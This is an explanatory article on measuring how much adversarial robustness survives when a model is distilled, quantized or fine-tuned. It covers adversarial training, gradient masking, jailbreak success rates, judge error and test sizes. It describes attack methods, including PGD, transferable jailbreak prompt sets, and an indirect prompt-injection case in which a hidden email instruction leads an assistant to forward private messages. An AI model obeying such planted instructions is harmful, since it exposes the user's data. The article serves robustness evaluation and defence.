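# Whether adversarial robustness survives when a model is distilled, quantized or fine-tuned into smaller variants

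## What robustness means and how smaller variants are made

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep working correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. For example, a doctored road sign may fool a car's camera system, or a user may find wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon. Developers harden a model by training it to withstand such inputs. They often harden one large model, the parent, and then derive variants from it that can run on phones, answer faster or cost less per query. Attackers will encounter the variants as well as the parent, so developers need to know how much of the hardening each variant has kept.

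One parent model can yield many variants. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, started from Apertus 8B, an openly documented language model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). They released 24 new models: three base models of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, a chat version of each, and 18 low-precision models for Nvidia chips and Apple devices. The new base models took less than 12% of the computing that went into the original. Panferov and colleagues tested the family for accuracy, not for resistance to attack, and they do not present Apertus 8B as a hardened model. If a developer had hardened the parent, the robustness of the 24 new models would still be unknown. Google states in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the smaller models in that series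 (Flash and below) also learn from a larger one, and Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes the practice as routine among leading AI labs.

### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but makes the model produce the output an attacker wants. This roughly follows the definition given by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In images, the change can be too slight for a person to notice.

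Any measurement of robustness depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system fully, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. The threat model can differ between a parent model and its variant. For example, a company may allow only queries to the parent but publish the weights of a small variant, which gives every attacker nearly white-box access to the variant.

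For image classifiers, researchers can write the threat model as mathematics. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined a set of permitted changes to each image and trained networks against the worst change in the set. With a limit of ε on the change to any pixel, the objective of adversarial training is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

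Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution that images and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel. Its norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change, so capping the norm at ε, the radius, means that no pixel can change by more than ε. L is the loss, which grows as the network's output departs from the correct label, and θ is the network's weights. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the developer picks the weights that make the average of those worst losses as small as possible.

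Finding the exact inner maximum is too hard for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack. An early single-step attack, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training on such images cut a network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the permitted range, takes many small steps that raise the loss, and after each step moves any pixel that has left that range back into it. The developer then trains the network to give the resulting image its correct label.

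The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attacks. Training for robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The ordinary one labelled 94.75% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained one labelled 76.54% of unaltered images and 44.46% of attacked images correctly. A developer who has given up 18 points of ordinary accuracy for robustness has good reason to want the smaller variants to be robust too.

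### Five kinds of robustness

The word "robustness" covers several properties, and a model can have one of them and lack the others.

Adversarial training aims to make a model robust to small input perturbations. The evidence for this robustness is that an attack searched for a perturbation that causes an error and didn't find one. An attack such as PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can lower the measurement. The measurement also doesn't cover changes outside the permitted set, such as rotating an image.

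Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call a network robust on an image if the correct class outscores every other class at every point within the radius ε. Checking this exactly is NP-hard, and in practice the worst-case running time grows very quickly with network size, so many verification programs compute a cautious bound instead. One simple method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer to get a range of possible scores for each class. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the network is proved robust on that image. However, the intervals widen as they pass through the layers, so the method can fail to certify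 a robust network.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which adversarial training tries to reduce. Interval propagation gives an upper bound, which certified training tries to reduce. Melis and colleagues explain that adversarially trained networks tend to be hard to certify, while certified training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. A certificate applies only to one exact set of weights, so each variant needs its own proof. No such proofs are available for large language models. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), formal worst-case guarantees are feasible only for small models in toy settings.

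The other three kinds concern language models. The least demanding is refusal of plain harmful requests, where a user asks outright for something such as instructions for self-harm and the model declines. The request isn't disguised, and nobody has searched for a wording that works. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind would class this as safety, meaning behaviour under normal conditions, and they reserve "security" for behaviour under deliberate manipulation. They give the example of a battery, where safety concerns how often it fails by itself and security concerns how easily an enemy can make it fail from a distance.

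Jailbreak resistance is a model's ability to keep refusing harmful requests when the user tries to get around the refusal, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or adding a string of characters that a program found by trial and error. Testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully under a specified attack. A model that refuses every plainly worded harmful request can still have a high attack success rate.

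In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. Shi and colleagues give the example of a person who regularly asks Gemini, Google's language model, to summarise unread emails. An attacker sends that person an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages. Gemini retrieves the email and may carry out the instructions, because current models do not perfectly separate commands to follow from data to read. The attacker doesn't know the private messages or the exact wording of the user's request, so they look for a single text that works as often as possible across many possible messages and requests. Shi and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and count a jailbreak as direct prompt injection, but "prompt injection" alone commonly means the indirect kind. They point out that even a perfectly safe model could obey, since forwarding an email is a legitimate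 request. A good record on harmful requests is therefore no evidence that a model resists injection. A weak model may also ignore the attacker's commands only because it follows all instructions badly, which does not show resistance either.

Developers commonly teach language models when to refuse through general safety training. They train the model on examples of good answers, then adjust it towards the answers that people or other models rate more highly. This process doesn't require searching for inputs that break the model, but some developers add such a search. For example, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on injection attacks. Shi and colleagues call this adversarial training, though they use the term loosely for any training on adversarial data, with no fixed radius and no worst case. If an experiment shows that a compressed chatbot refuses less often than its parent, the finding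 is mainly about general safety training. It is only indirect evidence about resistance built by training against attacks. The direct evidence about that kind of resistance comes mainly from image classifiers.

### Distillation, quantization and fine-tuning

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A classifier produces a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Those probabilities serve as soft labels, which carry more information than the bare correct answer: they show that the teacher finds a given dog rather like a wolf and not at all like a lorry. A setting called the temperature, t, controls how much of this detail comes through. The probability of class i is

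$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

Suppose the scores for dog, wolf and lorry are 4, 2 and 0. At t = 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At t = 4 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the lesser classes weigh more in training. The student's loss on an image x with the label y is then

$$\alpha\, t^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\|\,S_\theta^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y)$$

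T and S are the probabilities of teacher and student at temperature t, and θ now stands for the student's weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of T log(T/S), which is zero when T and S are equal and grows as they differ more. The second term is the ordinary loss on the correct label, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. The factor t² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. In clean distillation x is always an ordinary image, so the loss never directly compares student and teacher under attack. Robust distillation adds this comparison by training the student to match the teacher while the student's inputs are under attack.

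Language models use the same loss, with the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes. Panferov and colleagues gave the KL term a weight of 90%. Their teacher assigns a probability to each of about 131,000 tokens at every position in the text. They stored only the 256 highest probabilities per position, which still filled about 1.5 petabytes of disk.

Distillation takes fewer resources when the student trains on the teacher's written answers to a large set of prompts instead of on the teacher's probabilities. The student can then learn only what those answers show, so if none of the prompts is a harmful request, it has no refusals to copy.

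Whichever form of distillation a developer uses, the student is a new model, not a compressed copy of the old one. *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders* shows this for ordinary accuracy in a 2026 comparison of models that turn text into numerical codes for search. On the one search task used for distillation, a small student scored 78.04, while the teacher, quantized to 3 bits per weight, scored 64.46 and took up four times the storage. On a medical search task, a student scored 7.79, while general-purpose models scored between 31 and 39. The students had trained only on data from the first task, so the choice of data may explain the low score better than distillation itself.

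Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 at 4 bits. Developers may quantize only the weights, or also the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. Quantization doesn't change the number of weights or, as Goldblum and colleagues note, the number of multiplications and additions, though some hardware performs these faster at low precision. It can be a simple conversion after training, or it can involve more training. Panferov and colleagues rounded the weights at every step of a short extra training run on roughly 100 million tokens, in which the rounded model learned to match the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Their quantized chat models had 90 to 104% of the originals' accuracy on standard tests.

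Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A company may fine-tune a general model to answer questions about its products or to work in a specialised field such as the life sciences. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally doesn't change their number or precision.

Of the three, only quantization inherently reduces storage. Distillation makes a model smaller only when the developer chooses a smaller student. That is usually the goal, but Melis and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same architecture because they wanted provable robustness, not a smaller model. Fine-tuning doesn't shrink a model, but it often accompanies the reduction because a small model is most useful when it does one job well. A variant can go through all three. For example, a low-precision Apertus chat model with 0.5 billion parameters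 went through distillation, fine-tuning for chat, further training on preferred answers, and quantization with a second distillation. If such a model were less robust to attacks than its parent, any of these steps could be the cause.

### Two meanings of "adversarial distillation"

Robustness researchers, including Melis and colleagues in their title, use "adversarial distillation" for training in which the student's inputs are under attack. In policy, the same phrase means training on another company's model outputs without permission. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, uses it in that sense. Anthropic calls the practice "distillation attacks" and accuses three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April 2026, a US House committee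 advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions for the practice, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later, the White House issued a memorandum titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models", which IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* discusses. "Robust distillation" is a clearer name for the training method, and "unauthorised distillation" is a clearer name for the copying.

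The Frontier Model Forum warns that models distilled without permission learn little, if any, of the source model's safety training, but its brief reports no experiment to support this. Even if the warning is right, it applies to outsiders who collect selected answers and have no interest in the refusals. But a developer distilling its own model has the teacher's full probabilities and the original safety data, and can repeat the safety training on the student.

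## Measuring how much robustness a variant has kept

### Retention and its three comparisons

Retention is the variant's robustness divided by the parent's, measured under attacks of equal strength generated separately for each model. For example, Goldblum and colleagues distilled their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier into MobileNetV2, a lightweight network design. Against a 20-step PGD attack, the parent had a robust accuracy of 44.46% and the MobileNetV2 student 38.21%. The student's retention was 38.21 ÷ 44.46, or about 86%.

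To interpret that figure, a developer needs two more models of the variant's size, one unhardened and one hardened directly. The unhardened model shows how robust the variant would have been without a hardened parent. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinary classifier into MobileNetV2, the student labelled 93.53% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The other student's 38.21% must therefore have come from its hardened parent.

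Language models rarely start from zero, because even an unhardened one fails to answer some harmful requests. The developer can then subtract the unhardened model's score from both of the others:

$$\text{adjusted retention} = \frac{V - U}{P - U}$$

Suppose the variant withstands 70% of attacks (V), the parent 90% (P) and the unhardened model 60% (U). Plain retention, V/P, is 78%, but the variant has kept only a third of the robustness that hardening added, (V − U)/(P − U).

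Comparing a variant with a directly hardened model of the same size separates losses caused by the derivation from limits set by size. If direct hardening had brought a MobileNetV2 to 39%, a student at 38.21% would have lost almost none of the robustness its size allowed, but if direct hardening had reached 50%, the distillation method would account for the gap. The comparison requires a second hardening run, which deriving a variant was meant to avoid, but the same directly hardened model can be used for every variant of that size.

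Retention can also hide important changes. If the attack success rate is 5% on the parent and 8% on the variant, retention is 92 ÷ 95, or 97%, yet attackers succeed 60% more often. Developers should publish both rates beside the ratio. For classifiers, they should also publish accuracy on unaltered images, since a variant that has become worse at everything will lose robust accuracy too. The MobileNetV2 student's loss was specific to robustness, because the student was slightly more accurate than its parent on unaltered images (76.86% against 76.54%).

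### Replayed and fresh attacks

The easiest way to test a variant is to replay attacks that worked on the parent, but a low success rate can be misleading. An attack on a classifier usually stops just after it pushes an image across the boundary between two classes. Distillation or quantization moves that boundary slightly, so the same image may land back on the correct side while a slightly different one would fool the variant. Keeping only attacks that beat the parent also biases the comparison, because the parent fails all of them by construction and almost any change to the model will look like an improvement.

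Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how the strength of an attack affects its transfer to another model. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked one of them. They varied a margin, κ, by which the wrong class had to outscore every other class on the attacked network. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share of attacks that also fooled the other network rose steadily to nearly 100%. So if an attack that only just fooled the parent fails on the variant, that is weak evidence of robustness, but if it succeeds, it proves that the variant is vulnerable.

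A fresh attack is one the tester searches for on the variant itself, using the variant's weights if an attacker could have them. It is safest to count the variant as robust on an input only if both replayed and fresh attacks fail.

The case for replaying attacks is stronger with language models. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) point out that searching separately for each model produces different prompts, often with unequal computing budgets, and that small changes in the set-up can greatly change the success rate. They instead propose a fixed set of strong prompts. They ran four attack programs on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and kept the prompts that succeeded on the most models. On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for the plain requests in HarmBench, the source of their 200 harmful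 goals.

Replayed prompts can be strong attacks if they come from several models, and they allow an exact comparison between parent and variant. But they can't adapt to a weakness that only the variant has, and they become less informative over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page describes a set of 995 prompts from old conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The lab has results for 81 models and lists the set as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the better models well. A developer can use a fixed set to compare variants but still needs fresh attacks to estimate what a determined attacker could do.

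### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

A fresh attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The best-known case involved defensive distillation, a procedure proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The procedure trains a teacher at a high temperature, trains a student on the teacher's soft labels at the same temperature, and then runs the student at temperature 1. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it is not a smaller model.

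Defensive distillation appeared to work very well, cutting attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients, which an attacker uses to see how the output changes with each pixel, shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother and so less sensitive to small changes. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, by Papernot and McDaniel, reported that the method also stopped the single-step gradient attack.

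Carlini and Wagner found a different explanation for the small gradients. Training at temperature 100 divides every score by 100 before the scores become probabilities, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. At temperature 1, the scores stay that large. The earlier scores of 4, 2 and 0 for dog, wolf and lorry become 400, 200 and 0, and the probability of wolf falls from 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, and the same images fool the network.

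The attack now has nothing to follow. For an image x with correct class y, scores z and probabilities p, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the computer rounds p_y to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, every term becomes 0. Carlini and Wagner checked this explanation by summing the absolute values of the scores for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at temperature 100.

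In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner repaired an existing attack by dividing the scores by the temperature before computing gradients and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits on the distilled network, compared with 86% on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the higher rate doesn't prove that distillation made the network weaker, but the apparent protection was gone.

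*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a month later, introduced three new attacks that succeeded on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also repeated the experiment that had seemed to show the benefit of high temperatures. In the original experiment, attack success on MNIST had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 0.5% at temperature 100. With one of the new attacks, temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed to fool the network. Attacks made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one, reaching 100% success at κ = 40. The single-step attack kept failing even after the scores were rescaled, and this remained unexplained.

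Gradient masking is a failure in which the model gives an attack no useful gradient, although inputs that fool it still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not rely on masking, and the network trained this way still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

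Developers can mask gradients by accident when they make a variant. Ordinary distillation carries less risk of this than defensive distillation, because the teacher is normally trained at temperature 1 and so gives the student scores of normal size to match. Quantization is riskier if it rounds the intermediate values as well as the weights. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase, and the gradient on each step is zero. Testers can work around this with a method from Athalye and colleagues, which runs the model forwards with the rounding in place, then computes the gradient as though rounding left its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful, although the attack may need more steps.

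### Checking the attack

Because a weak attack and a robust model give the same result, testers have to check the attack before they trust the score. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- Single-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the weights beat attacks that use them.
- An attack allowed unlimited changes to the image still fails on some images.
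- Random guessing within the permitted range finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

These signs may not reveal every case, so testers also need attacks that fail in different ways. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

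One of the PGD versions replaces the usual loss with a ratio that inflated scores can't distort. For a correctly classified image whose three highest scores are z₁, z₂ and z₃, a simple form of it is

$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

This loss is −0.5 for the scores 4, 2 and 0, and also for 400, 200 and 0. Scaling up the scores, which made defensive distillation look strong, therefore has no effect on the loss.

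Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Croce, Rauber and Hein had already found, in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), that a gradient-free attack gave robust accuracies similar to or significantly lower than those from established gradient attacks.

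More steps do not always make an attack much stronger. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester then combined 100 steps with 1,000 random starting points per image and got 52.9%. That test used only 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about three points either way, and part of the drop may be chance. Even so, a tester who increased only the steps would have concluded too early that the attack had reached its limit. A better rule is to keep increasing both steps and starting points until accuracy stops falling. *MemLoss* (2025) describes such a check, in which increasing both lowered robust accuracy only slightly.

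Standard attacks are still not enough by themselves. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows why. The developers of a defence called Sabre tested it with five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, but treated attacks designed specifically against it as out of scope. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that testers should ask why existing attacks fail on a model and redesign them to remove that obstacle. For a variant, this means looking first at what the derivation changed, such as the scale of the scores or the rounding.

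### Scoring language models

Language models need separate scores for plain harmful requests and for requests that use an attack, and separate scores for single messages and longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed frontier models and found that using both single-message and multi-message attacks ranked the models differently from using either kind alone.

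An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why a developer can't compare a parent model tested with one try per request to a variant tested with 50.

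Equal budgets can mean equal attempts or equal money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research group FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Less than $300 was enough to jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the other two models withstood the attacks. The choice of budget matters for small variants because they usually cost less per query. If a variant costs a tenth as much as its parent, the same money buys ten times as many attempts. Equal attempts are the right basis for measuring how much robustness a variant has kept, since they show how distillation, quantization or fine-tuning changed the model, though equal money is closer to the risk after release.

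Human testers' experience can also make the comparison unequal. Scale Labs notes that testers who know a model well may write better jailbreaks for it. Its testers practised on models from other companies, chosen partly because they seemed less likely to be distilled from the models under test. A parent and its variant can't be separated this way, but the developer can hide which model is which and vary the order in which testers try them.

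Someone, or usually another model, must then judge each answer, and judges disagree about partial answers. If a model declines but adds a few useful details, one judge may record a refusal and another a success. Even a consistent judge makes errors that distort the comparison. If p is the true attack success rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

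$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose parent and variant both give harmful answers 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those answers. If the judge also wrongly flags 3% of the parent's other answers, the parent's measured rate is 7.4%. If the variant writes more confused text and the judge wrongly flags 6% of its other answers, the variant's measured rate is 10.2%. The variant looks less safe, although the true rates are equal. Testers can detect such errors by having people score a sample of answers from each model, not only from the parent.

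Severe quantization can make a model's output incoherent. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases will count nonsense as compliance, so the variant will appear to have lost its safety training. If the judge instead requires usable harmful content, it will count nonsense as safe, and a broken model will appear robust. Testers should record incoherent answers as a separate category and compare the variant's performance on ordinary tasks with the original model's.

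A model can also get a good safety score by refusing too much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. A variant that refuses more of both has become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as political bias. For each type of harm, it includes harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. The final score averages the results on both, with more weight given to refusing the harmful requests.

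A combined score is useful for choosing between models, but it can stay the same when a variant becomes less robust. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A parent that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 93.3. A variant that refuses 92% and answers 96% also scores 93.3, even though it complies with 60% more harmful requests. Developers should therefore compare the variant with its parent on each rate separately.

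Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests or answers. The local setup reflects what a motivated attacker could do, since anyone with the weights can leave out the classifier. However, it makes a closed parent harder to compare with an open variant, because the parent's score may include requests that a classifier blocked, while the variant's score depends only on its own refusals. To measure how much robustness the variant has kept, a developer should test both models without classifiers. A second test, with each model set up as customers or attackers will encounter it, shows the risk in use.

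### How many prompts are enough

Small differences in attack success rate need large tests. To compare two models on separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts per model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true attack success rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For rates of 5% and 8%, the result is 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 prompts per model.

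| Parent's attack success rate | Variant's attack success rate | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | about 8,150 |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,055 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |

With only 200 prompts per model, a test has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise in attack success rate from 5% to 8%. A finding of "no significant loss" on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the variant lost no robustness.

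Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because only the prompts where their results differ provide information about the change. Suppose 4% of prompts succeed on both models, 1% only on the parent and 4% only on the variant. The rates are still 5% and 8%, but about 430 shared prompts are now enough. Replayed attacks have this practical advantage. With fresh attacks, the tester can still pair results by harmful request, although the wording will differ.

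A variant that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If the true attack success rate is 1%, there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that 300 independent attempts will all fail, so a test of that size can't rule out a true rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no attempt succeeds, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of attempts. A developer who wants to show a rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

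These figures are valid only if the attempts are independent. Thirty requests in ten wordings each make 300 attempts, but a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. If the results within each request have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. In that case, new kinds of request and attack add more information than new wordings.

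In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen in light of the earlier answers, were enough to estimate a model's full score, which reduced the testing needed by 97 to 99%. This saving depends on the tested model following patterns seen in the others, and a variant with unusual damage may not. The short test could help a developer decide which variants to examine first, but it can't rule out rare failures. If a variant fails on 1% of attacks, ten independent attempts have less than a one-in-ten chance of exposing any failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that even a million random tests have under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas a deliberate search for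 the worst case may find it.

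## How far small size alone limits robustness

A variant may be less robust to attacks than its parent because it lost robustness when it was derived, or because it is too small to be as robust. A better distillation method can recover the lost robustness, but if size is the limit, the developer needs a larger variant. This distinction matters mainly for distillation into a smaller student, since quantization and fine-tuning normally leave the number of weights unchanged.

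### Why robustness takes more capacity

A robust classifier has to give the right label everywhere within the permitted distance of each training image, which can require a more complicated boundary between the classes than an ordinary classifier needs to label the images themselves. Mądry and colleagues made this argument with a drawing, but it can also be shown with four points. Suppose class A has points at (0, 0.1) and (2, 0.1), and class B has points at (1, −0.1) and (3, −0.1). A horizontal line at height 0 separates them. If an attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 0.3, each point becomes a square that extends 0.2 past the line. The squares don't overlap, so a robust boundary exists, but it has to zigzag below the A squares and above the B squares. If the limit were 0.05, the horizontal line would still separate the squares.

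Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, calculated how the required network size grows with the radius. They divided the radius by half the distance between the two closest training examples with different labels, and called the result ρ. Above ρ = 1 the regions around those two examples overlap, so no classifier can be right throughout both. For N training examples of d numbers each, Kim and colleagues proved that robustness costs almost nothing when ρ is tiny (at most 1/(5N√d)). Roughly √N parameters are then enough, as they are for ordinary fitting. For larger ρ, there are data sets that a network can fit robustly only if the number of units in its first layer is at least

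$$\rho^2 \min(N-1,\, d)$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. For a data set of that size, the minimum under straight-line distance is 31 units at ρ = 0.1 and 768 at ρ = 0.5. Connecting 768 units to the input takes about 2.4 million weights. If the limit instead applies to each pixel separately, the minimum is 3,072 units for any ρ above 0.5. CIFAR-10 itself may need fewer, because the proof concerns the hardest data sets of that size.

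Robustness on new images can require a far larger network. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network of reasonable size can be robust on all its training examples, but that the network may have to grow exponentially with d to achieve low error on new examples under attack. This holds even for some classes that a straight boundary separates. Resistance to random noise also doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs tasks on which a simple classifier stays accurate under random noise, but every simple classifier fails under attack and only a more complex one is robust.

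Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, each twice the size of the one before. The smallest ones could learn to read digits from unaltered images, but when trained against PGD, they gave every image the same label. A student that small can't match a robust teacher, and a somewhat larger one may still be unable to learn some training images robustly.

However, a failed training run doesn't prove that the network was too small. According to *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), many small networks have robust weight settings that adversarial training with a fixed radius fails to find. Raising the radius gradually during training helps, and developers have also obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones (deleting some of their weights). A directly hardened model of the variant's size may therefore be less robust than that size allows, and a well-distilled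 student could beat it. Robustness also depends on data and computing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) draws on 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 and concludes that developers have ample room to shrink robust classifiers while also reducing the extra computing needed to train them.

### One family trained at many sizes

For language models, the most controlled evidence on size comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. The hardened models came from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so they differ mainly in size.

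Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers for six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, checking a password, comparing the lengths of two words, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and picking the more harmless of two. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text to make the model choose the wrong label. One attack used gradients to find a new string for each input, one searched through likely continuations, and one guessed at random.

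Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were equally mixed. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's account of an earlier stage of the work, reports that the random seed or the choice of training checkpoint could affect robustness more than a twofold, and sometimes a tenfold, difference in size.

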